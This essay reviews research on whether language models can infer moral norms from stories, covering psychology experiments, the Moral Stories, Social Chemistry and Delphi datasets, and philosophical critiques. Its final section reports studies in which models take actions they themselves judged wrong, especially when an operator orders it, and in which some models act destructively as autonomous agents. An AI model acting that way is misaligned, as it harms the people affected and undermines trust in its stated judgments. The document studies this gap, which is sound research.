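If the argument about norm learning is right, a machine that can infer why Dana kept her seat and what happened as a result should be better at finding the rule about seats than a machine that can't. Few researchers have compared models this way. Psychologists have run related experiments with people, but the participants already knew the norm and only had to judge an act by it.

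### How people use beliefs, wishes and outcomes

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, varied three facts independently to find out which ones people rely on. In one story, Jenny and a partner are welding metal in a sculpture class. Jenny either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and she either thinks the heat will reach the hand or doesn't. The metal then either burns the hand or does no harm, because the partner happens to let go. Cushman wrote all eight versions for each of eight settings. Volunteers on a website each read one story from every setting and answered one kind of question on a seven-point scale, with 160 people for each question.

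The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each fact explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

These percentages exaggerate the contrasts because they are based on squared differences. Taking square roots shows that belief changed the average wrongness rating about 4.5 times as much as the outcome did, but changed the blame rating only about 1.5 times as much. People consider a failed attempt to burn someone almost as wrong as a successful one, but they blame the person less for it.

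In a further experiment, the partner lets go and is then burned by a different piece of hot metal. People assigned less blame for attempted harm in such cases than when nobody got hurt, although Jenny acted the same way in both. Cushman suggests that two processes compete. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, while in the other they start from an act and examine the state of mind behind it. On this account, a burn from another source prompts people to look for its cause, and they blame Jenny less because she didn't cause it.

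This matters for learning norms because stories often show blame and punishment, the judgments that depend most on luck. In Cushman's opening example, Hal and Peter both drive home drunk and skid. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. Peter kills a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. A machine that measured wrongness by punishment would infer that the two men had broken very different rules. To infer that they broke the same one, it has to separate what each man did and knew from what happened next.

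People usually judge killing as worse than letting die, and harm used as a means as worse than harm that is a side effect. Cushman and Young (2011) found evidence that these verdicts depend on earlier, nonmoral judgments about who caused the harm and whether they intended it. This further supports the argument, which requires the nonmoral judgments to come first.

However, Cushman told participants what Jenny believed and wanted, so they didn't have to infer it. They also already knew that burning people is wrong. The welding experiments show that people use someone's beliefs and desires to apply a norm, but not that they need this information to learn one.

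### When the verdict comes first

Sometimes people's moral judgement of an action seems to affect what they infer about the intention behind it. *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003) describes an experiment in which 78 people in a Manhattan park read one of two stories about a company chairman. In the first, a vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. In the second story, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little about that.

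In the first group, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the second group said he helped it intentionally. A second experiment, with 42 other people and a story about a lieutenant who doesn't care what happens to his soldiers, found 77% and 30%. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. Knobe concluded that people are more willing to call a side effect intentional when they consider it bad.

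Dana wanted to stay seated on the bus, and a side effect was that the old man had to stand. Readers who think she should have got up may therefore be more inclined to say she left him standing intentionally.

The result can be interpreted in other ways. In a later reply to critics, Knobe notes that Adams and Steadman accept the finding about ordinary language but question what it shows about the concept of intentional action, since people may say "intentionally" just to convey that the chairman deserves blame. Lymer and Blomberg (2019), in *Experimental Philosophy, Ethnomethodology, and Intentional Action*, argue that Knobe's interpretation rests on an abstract version of the story that differs from what participants read. The wording matters because the vice-president says "but it will also harm" in one story and "and it will also help" in the other, so only the first chairman dismisses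 a warning. Dismissing it may itself be evidence about his state of mind.

Similar findings exist for other inferences. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe "backwards inference", in which knowing an outcome changes what people think someone had in mind. *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) discusses evidence that moral judgments can also affect what people think caused an event.

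These findings give more reason to doubt that readers must infer intentions and effects before they can find a norm. They also suggest that even the motives workers wrote for ATOMIC may reflect the workers' own moral judgments.

### The same goal, reached in two ways

Most of the evidence about models comes from *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020). Mechanical Turk workers wrote its 12,000 stories, each of which has seven parts and is based on a norm from an earlier collection.

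| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Norm | People should keep their pets on a leash |
| Situation | James takes his energetic border collie on long walks |
| Intention | He wants to tire her out |
| Moral action | He walks her on the leash for an hour |
| Its consequence | She flops on the floor at home, exhausted |
| Immoral action | He lets her off the leash to run around |
| Its consequence | She jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control |

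Emelin and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to classify actions as moral or immoral, a task on which guessing would score 50%. They gave it increasing amounts of information and used three difficult test sets. One had norms unlike those in the training stories, another avoided words that often marked an action as moral or immoral, and theoth­er paired actions with similar wording in each story.

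| What RoBERTa received | Unfamiliar norms | No telltale words | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Action and norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Accuracy on the action alone was four or five points lower in the two sets that control the wording, so RoBERTa was using some cues in the wording. The remaining 79% or 80% accuracy need not come from such cues, because a model that has learned from ordinary text that people leash their dogs can recognise the immoral action without being given the norm.

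Adding the situation and intention helped by one to four points, but the study added them together, so we can't tell how much the intention contributed. It probably contributed little, because both actions in a story serve the same intention. James wants to tire out his dog whichever action he takes, whereas Cushman varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner. Moral Stories therefore can't show whether it helps a model to know that one person stayed seated out of selfishness and another because of a broken leg.

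### Does the consequence give the answer away?

The gain from consequences is less impressive given that RoBERTa scored 98% to 99% with only the action and the consequence as input. Workers tended to write pleasant consequences for moral actions and unpleasant ones for immoral actions. Emelin and colleagues point out that a model could therefore solve the task just by detecting which consequences were unpleasant. The difficult test sets don't prevent this, because the researchers chose the stories for this task by the wording of the actions or norms.

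*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) trained models on scenarios labelled as right or wrong. It compares moral classification to a harder form of sentiment prediction, in which the model predicts whether people *would* react positively or negatively.

Some of these clues are real evidence of a norm rather than artifacts. A newcomer might learn that dogs belong on leashes by seeing a pedestrian get angry. But the newcomer has to connect the anger with the leash, while RoBERTa only had to detect that something bad had happened. Emelin and colleagues suggest that the pattern mostly matches reality, which is doubtful for small breaches, since a dog off her leash usually runs around and goes home without incident.

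### Writing the missing norm

In a harder task that comes closer to the original argument, the researchers hid the norm and had T5, another language model, write it. Detecting unpleasantness isn't enough for this task, because the model has to identify what was wrong. Experienced workers then judged whether the generated norm explained the difference between the two actions in each of 200 test stories.

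| What T5 received | Relevant norms |
|---|---|
| Both actions | 71% |
| Both actions, situation and intention | 69% |
| All of these and the consequences people wrote | 74% |
| All of these and consequences a model wrote | 74% |

The last row comes closest to testing the argument directly. One model wrote ten possible consequences for each action, a second chose the most plausible, and T5 wrote the norm from those. Inferring the consequences first raised the score from 69% to 74%, as much as receiving the real ones did. Emelin and colleagues call this an effective strategy for learning norms.

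The five-point gain is weak evidence. It is a difference of ten stories, and with 200 stories each score has a standard error of about three points, so the gain could be chance. T5 also scored 71% from the actions alone, so the gain over the simplest method is only three points. The paper also defines the norm as part of the input to the model that writes the consequences. Unless the researchers removed it for this test, the consequences could have contained hints of the answer.

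T5 also saw both a good and a bad way of doing the same thing, an advantage that readers of ordinary stories lack. The bus story shows only what Dana did, so a reader must imagine the alternative.

Models were worse at predicting the consequences of bad behaviour than of good behaviour. Given the full context, T5 wrote plausible consequences for 85% of the moral actions but only 68% of the immoral ones. Choosing the best of ten candidates raised these figures to 89% and 80%. The weakness matters because the consequences of breaking a norm often reveal what the norm is.

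### Rules of thumb without motives

A model can also learn norms from people who state them. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations, 30,000 from ROCStories and the rest from an advice column and two Reddit forums. Workers read a situation and wrote one to five *rules of thumb*, each with an action and a judgment of it. Their instructions were to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as if to a five-year-old.

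For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include:

- It is unacceptable to injure a person.
- People should not steal from others.
- It is OK to want to take revenge.

The first and third rules apply to the narrator, and the second applies to the friend. Unlike a single verdict on the story, this format can therefore record that both people did wrong.

Workers also labelled the rules and the actions in them. They guessed how many people would agree with each rule, and estimated how much social pressure people feel to do or avoid the action and whether it is legal. These labels can differ for the same action, because people may think something is wrong but leave it to the individual, or feel strong pressure to do something that has no moral importance.

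Forbes and colleagues then fine-tuned several language models to write rules for new situations, and people rated the rules' relevance from 1 to 3. Rules drawn at random scored 1.25, and rules borrowed from the most similar training situation scored 2.00. GPT-2 XL scored 2.53 and T5 scored 2.78. The same GPT-2 XL design without pretraining scored only 1.37, so pretraining on ordinary text provided much of the ability to find a relevant rule.

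Labels were harder to get right. On a measure where 1 is perfect, GPT-2 XL scored 0.82 for legality, 0.45 for social pressure and 0.42 for how many people would agree with the rule. But when people rated randomly chosen rules that workers had written and labelled, the workers' labels scored only 0.80, 0.53 and 0.48. So the low scores partly reflect disagreement between people about how strong a norm is or how many others share it.

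These models wrote relevant rules without receiving a separate list of intentions, reactions or consequences, although some situations mention a motive. This doesn't show that they could learn a norm from a story, because they were trained on norms that people had already stated. Forbes and colleagues describe the reverse relationship, in which norms help readers understand why characters act as they do.

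### The missing experiment

A more direct test would be to give a moral classifier COMET's inferences about a story and see whether its judgments improve. Researchers have done this for emotions. *COSMIC* (2020) used COMET to help a model identify the feelings of speakers in a conversation, and *CHARET* (2021) used COMET's inferences about intentions, reactions and effects to track the emotions of characters in stories. No one seems to have run an equivalent experiment on moral judgment with current models.

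One reason may be how researchers usually test moral competence. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that most evaluations check whether a model's verdicts match people's on carefully chosen scenarios. A match doesn't show what the model inferred to reach its verdict.

The best recent evidence on whether a separate reasoning stage helps is indirect. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model write the norms that apply to a question and another answer the question using those norms. For example, a request for sunscreen advice might call for a norm about clothing. The researchers trained the first model to identify the norm from a scene. They described each of 340 norms in three scenes, one before anyone had acted, one in which someone followed the norm and one in which someone broke it, and added 270 violations of other norms.

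The table shows how often the answers included at least one relevant norm on SafeWorld, a test of cultural knowledge.

| Help given to the answering model | Answers with a relevant norm |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4% |
| Norms from the untrained model | 72.7% |
| Norms from the untrained model after a stage of reasoning | 67.3% |
| Norms from the untrained model after three examples | 74.1% |
| Norms from the trained model | 76.8% |

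Giving the answering model norms made the largest difference, though the model that wrote them was more than twice its size. Reasoning before writing the norms made the results worse. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask for reasoning about intentions or consequences in particular, so this result is evidence only against the idea that any extra step will help. The benefit of training is also uncertain. When people checked answers to 50 of the questions, they found a relevant norm in 75% of the answers based on three examples and 73% of the answers based on training.

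Other new tests make the model a newcomer. In *SCENE* (2026), it joins a group chat whose members follow a hidden norm, and it has to learn the norm from how they act and how they respond to its mistakes. The introduction describes college friends who joke, instead of offering sympathy, when one of them shares bad news. *Reading the Room* (2026) includes a separate step in which the newcomer infers what each person believes the norm is and whether that person is teaching or enforcing it. Running the same test with and without this step would show whether it is necessary.

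*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) varies the reactions directly. Someone who breaks a norm, for instance by littering, may be met with silence, gentle advice or a scolding, and someone who follows it may or may not be praised. This could separate the effect of the reaction from that of the act, but only if the norm is unfamiliar, because a model that has already learned that people shouldn't litter can identify the violation without the scolding.

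### Necessary, helpful or bypassed?

Models have read so many explicit rules that they can often recognise a familiar norm in a story without working it out from the characters' reactions. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that they can even predict such norms better than individual people do. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a model that learned from 1.7 million explicit judgments. Its makers built it on Unicorn, which had already been trained on commonsense questions, so Delphi is a poor example of a model that learned norms without social commonsense.

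Applying a norm fairly still requires more than the norm itself. Cushman's results suggest that to match people's verdicts, a model must infer what Jenny believed, even if it learned from a rulebook that burning people is wrong. Models may make such inferences without writing them down, so a model that succeeds without COMET's help may still be using them.

The claim that these inferences are necessary is most plausible when nobody has stated the norm. A newcomer to the group of friends who joke about bad news can't look up their rule. After the first joke, they have to work out whether it was meant kindly and whether the person who shared the news felt better or worse.

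## Is predicting how people will react the same as judging what is right?

People can know a group's rule without agreeing with it. A newcomer may work out that a group of friends jokes about bad news and still think the habit unkind. It can be hard to tell whether a language model's output reports a rule or makes a moral judgment, because the same few words can express either. A model might output any of four statements about Dana, and different evidence would count against each.

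| Output | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The other passengers will be angry. | They shrug and go on reading. |
| People here disapprove of what she did. | Most local people, when asked, don't mind. |
| People call it wrong. | Most people call it her own business. |
| It is wrong. | She had a good reason, such as a broken leg. |

People can be angry about an act without disapproving of it. Passengers may be furious when their driver stops for an ambulance, though none of them thinks he should have driven on. Many people also disapprove of noisy eating without calling it wrong. Watching or questioning people could settle the first three claims, but someone who doubts that Dana did wrong needs to be given a reason. Answering SimpleToM's question about whether Mary's purchase was reasonable also requires a judgment, although the gold answer is based on what three checkers thought.

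### The missing premise

David Hume made the best-known objection to moving from "people call it wrong" to "it is wrong". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, he complained that other moralists pass without comment from statements linked by "is" to statements linked by "ought". Applied to the bus, the step looks like this:

1. Nearly everyone calls it wrong to keep the seat.
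2. So it is wrong to keep the seat.

The conclusion follows only if an act is wrong whenever nearly everyone calls it wrong. No survey could establish that premise. If we also let majorities decide what is acceptable, the first person to condemn slavery in a society that approved of it would have been mistaken by definition.

This is the dominant twentieth-century reading of Hume, but some philosophers think he meant only that nobody could discover right and wrong by reasoning alone, without ever feeling approval or disapproval. On this reading, someone who already has moral concepts could still infer a verdict from facts about how observers feel. A machine that has learned many such facts might then be able to infer verdicts too.

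*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses another distinction, drawn by the social psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues, between *descriptive norms*, which concern what most people do, and *injunctive norms*, which concern what people approve or disapprove of. An injunctive norm sounds like an "ought", but it is still a fact about a group that it holds that norm. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of smoking in enclosed spaces, which was harmful even when it was normal in much of the world. The paper also cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri on how people confuse the two kinds of norm. People are more likely to say that others should avoid an act if they believe most people do avoid it.

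Models can distinguish between some of these questions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* describes a test in which six models read about someone who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models nearly always answered that it is right to report the crime, with median rates above 90%. They answered much less often that people do report it, especially when the culprit was close to the witness. In one case, o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend for burglary but that people wouldn't do it.

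So these models don't simply base their verdicts on what they predict people will do, but they may still base them on what they predict people will approve of. The study can't show whether they do, because it treats "Is it right to report?" as a question about an injunctive norm, and a model's "yes" could reflect either what people approve of or what is right.

### Three reactions that mislead

Suppose a girl tells a teacher that an older boy has been taking another child's lunch money, and the next day the whole playground jeers at her. A good model could predict the jeering, her misery and the silence of the next child who sees something. It could also correctly state the local norm that children don't tell. But a machine that judged right and wrong by the jeers would learn to protect bullies. So would one that relied on the shortcut in Moral Stories, where unpleasant consequences usually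 mark the immoral act. The model could also predict that the girl's parents would probably praise her, but it would need something besides these predictions to decide whether the children or the parents are right.

In another case, a carer takes £20 a month from a rich man's drawer, and nobody ever finds out. It would be correct to predict that people will feel nothing about it. We could instead ask what they *would* feel if they knew, and a model with ordinary social knowledge can predict that they would be angry. That prediction agrees with most people's verdict, but it doesn't explain what was wrong during the years when nobody was angry. If people would be angry because of something about the act, such as that it takes what belongs to another person, then a judge needs to recognise that feature of the act.

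Predicting the reaction in the last case requires theory of mind. A nephew who manages his aunt's savings pays himself out of them and tells her that the market has fallen. She thanks him. A model that tracks her false belief can predict both her gratitude and the anger she would probably feel if she learned the truth. But she might instead forgive him and say that she would have given him the money anyway. Her forgiveness would matter, but it wouldn't show that he had been entitled to deceive her, since he is her only visitor and she might forgive him to avoid losing him.

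In each case, we correct the reaction before we trust it. We discount the reactions of children who want to stay on good terms with the bully, imagine anger that nobody feels, and ask what the aunt would say if she knew the truth and didn't need her nephew. Some philosophers hold that right and wrong consist entirely in reactions corrected in this way.

### The case for treating a verdict as a prediction

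Hume thought that moral distinctions come from feelings of approval and disapproval, though he did not mean whatever anyone happens to feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people judge character from a "common point of view". They set their own interests aside and sympathise with those who deal with the person they are judging. They also ignore accidents of fortune, such as a prison sentence that keeps a generous man from helping anyone. Adam Smith objected, as *Moral Reason versus Moral Feeling* (2001) summarises him, that moral approval requires an impartial spectator. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth specified such an observer in detail. His ideal observer knows all the nonmoral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, has no personal stake or special attachments, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. The theory then says:

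act X is wrong if and only if an ideal observer would disapprove of X

If that is true, "it is wrong" is a prediction after all, but about an observer who doesn't exist. Hume compared moral qualities to colours. A white shirt looks red under a red lamp, but we call it white because of how it looks to normal eyes in daylight. On this view, the children on the playground reacted to the girl's report in poor conditions for judging it.

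The theory fits the way people argue. Someone who defends Dana will mention the plaster cast under her coat, implying that the passengers would react differently if they knew about it. The theory can also explain why approval of slavery did not make it right. Many of those who approved profited from slavery or had never seriously imagined being enslaved, so their approval does not count. If the theory is right, a machine that could predict reactions under conditions that never occur might be able to judge right and wrong without a separate moral faculty.

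Crowd workers meet some of Firth's conditions better than the people in a story do. A worker who reads about Dana wasn't on the bus, doesn't know her and gains nothing from either verdict. Models have also become good at predicting such raters' judgments. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variation in people's average ratings of how appropriate 555 everyday acts were.

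But the raters know only what the text mentions, and they may share the prejudices of the populations they come from. Researchers could bring them somewhat closer to the ideal by revealing facts the text leaves out, having them describe the scene from each person's side, swapping the characters' nationalities or incomes, and asking them again after they have read objections. Verdicts that stayed the same through all this would be better evidence than first reactions, and a model trained on them would be predicting the judgments of a better observer.

 

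Saying what the ideal observer should be like is harder. Suppose a woman sees her brother commit a burglary. An observer with no special attachments would treat him like any other burglar, and many people think that a sister who did so would be missing something. To decide whether the ideal observer should give weight to loyalty, we have to judge how much loyalty is right, which is the kind of moral question the observer was supposed to answer. Better prediction can't settle this, because we have to choose the observer before we can predict how it would react.

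### What Delphi learned and how well

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, is the best-known attempt to learn moral judgments from a crowd. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, has about 1.7 million items, about 87% of them from Social Chemistry 101. The rest come from a set of clear-cut moral scenarios, a collection of offensive posts, pairs of acts that people had compared, and Moral Stories.

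The 1.7 million items come from far fewer human judgments. Jiang and colleagues turned each action in Moral Stories into six items by phrasing it as a statement and as a question, with and without the situation and intention. Moral Stories has 12,000 stories with two actions each, so this produced 144,000 items. They also automatically reversed rules of thumb to produce statements that Delphi should reject.

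Delphi answers in two main forms. In the free-form version, it takes an act or a question and labels the act good, discretionary or bad, adding a phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes/no version, it agrees or disagrees with a moral statement, for example answering "no, we should" to "we should not pay women and men equally". In a third, less prominent form, it chooses the more acceptable of two acts.

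| Task | Delphi | GPT-3, 30 examples | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| Bad or not bad | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Agree or disagree | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |

Delphi's usually quoted accuracy, 92.8%, is the average of two other scores, which measure how often human raters accepted its written answers in each form. In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues report 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. GPT-3 had reached 82.8% with 30 examples, so part of Delphi's lead probably came from being trained on the sort of answer the Norm Bank contains. Delphi scored 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the data, or about 1,400 items.

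Another comparison bears on whether a model needs social commonsense to learn norms. When Delphi's makers replaced Unicorn with T5, the same network without the training on commonsense questions, accuracy on "bad or not bad" fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. The extra training may have made so little difference on this test because T5 had already learned enough from ordinary text.

Delphi adjusts well to some changes of context. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Other changes confuse it:

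- Practising the drums is okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30.
- Torturing a cat "in secret" is cruel, but doing it "if others don't see it" is okay.
- Genocide is wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs".
- Spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children is okay, and $15 billion is wasteful, according to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*.

The answers about the cat resemble the case of the undiscovered theft, but they don't show that Delphi labels any unseen act acceptable, because it labeled the same secret act wrong when the wording changed.

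Jiang and colleagues also combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, and with 6.1% of those about people's wealth or social class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. The first wording can also describe the rights people have in practice, so some of the disagreements may accurately reflect that people are denied those rights.

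### Does averaged opinion amount to ethics?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole enterprise. Training teaches a model to estimate

p(j | s)

the probability that people like those in the data would give judgment *j* of situation *s*. At best, they argue, the model imitates one population at one time. Yet it prints "it's wrong", and a moral judgment says how things ought to be. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the critique, already accused Delphi's makers of confusing descriptive with normative ethics.

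Talat and colleagues' second argument is that averaging people's moral judgments does not show what is right. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate, but an ox has a weight that we can check, and they deny that morality has anything similar. They point to hostility towards Roma people, which is a majority view in parts of Europe and which they consider unethical. Societies correct such views through debate, which is not possible with an average.

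Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions from many countries without endorsing them. They would need further arguments to say that everyone should accept the majority's opinions, and they don't offer any. They add that defenders of objective moral truth could see averaging people's opinions as a way of approaching that truth, just as averaging guesses can approach the number of marbles in a jar.

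Even if there is a moral truth to approach, the comparison with marbles is weaker than it seems, because averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that raters share. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters' individual errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, and that a shared prejudice moves every rating by one point. With 100 raters, the standard error from individual differences shrinks to 1.5/√100 = 0.15, but the prejudice still moves the average by one point.

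Comparing Delphi to a survey describes its training fairly, but not its output. A survey reports what share of people call an act wrong, while Delphi outputs the judgment itself. Much of the criticism would no longer apply if Delphi answered that 88 of 100 American raters would call the act rude. Talat and colleagues go too far, though, when they say that producing a moral judgment is normative whatever the context. An actor can say "it's wrong" on stage without telling anyone what to do. How the judgment is used matters more, and the critics have a good point about that. Delphi's makers used it to choose the more moral continuation of a story, and other researchers used it to steer agents in text games. In those systems, the crowd's opinion serves as a norm, whatever Delphi's makers call it.

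Jiang and colleagues make a stronger case about disagreement than their critics, who say that conflicting judgments can't be the basis for a normative system. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a method, *reflective equilibrium*, that starts from conflicting judgments and revises both judgments and principles until they fit together. Delphi supplies only the starting judgments. Its makers used a principle that didn't come from the crowd's judgments when they counted every disagreement with human rights as an error.

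The journal version describes Delphi more narrowly, as a system trained to predict the moral judgments of US participants, and says that it isn't ready to be an authoritative guide. It also describes a hybrid that combines Delphi's answers with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, uses COMET to infer intentions and effects, and selects the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. The hybrid did 3.7% better on difficult queries from the public and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. This nearly tests whether COMET's inferences improve moral judgment, but the hybrid added the rules at the same time, so the gain could be due to either.

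### Acting on a verdict

A model can also give a sound verdict and then act against it. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a questionnaire about ten values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. The models then chose among actions in 3,000 situations from Reddit, where each option expressed a different value. The correlation between the values they professed and the values their choices expressed averaged only 0.32. The models were not much less consistent than the 47 people tested, whose correlation was 0.41.

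These choices were still answers to multiple-choice questions, and they concerned which values to prioritize rather than whether an act was right or wrong. The size of such a gap also depends on how researchers measure it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that letting models give neutral answers about their values raised the correlation substantially, while letting them stay neutral in the concrete situations lowered it to zero or below for many models.

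*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares verdicts and actions more directly. The model OLMo-3 took an action it had judged wrong in about 19% of the scenarios, and in 58% when an operator explicitly ordered it to. The researchers had selected the scenarios partly by what the model did in them, so the 19% doesn't estimate how often this happens in general. Noise and changes in framing alone produced a gap of about 10%. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the gap between judgment and action widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents, and that some models that score well on moral judgment have acted destructively in that role under conflicting goals or social pressure.

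Knowing about ethics may not make people behave better either. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that professional ethicists behave no better than comparison groups.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models held patients responsible for behaviour that had damaged their health, but considered it unfair to allocate care on that basis. They rated the unfairness at 5.6, while people rated it at 3.9. A doctor can likewise think that a smoker caused his own illness and still treat him when his turn comes. More reasoning widened the gap, which suggests that it came from applying a second principle and not from a weakness such as forgetting the first.
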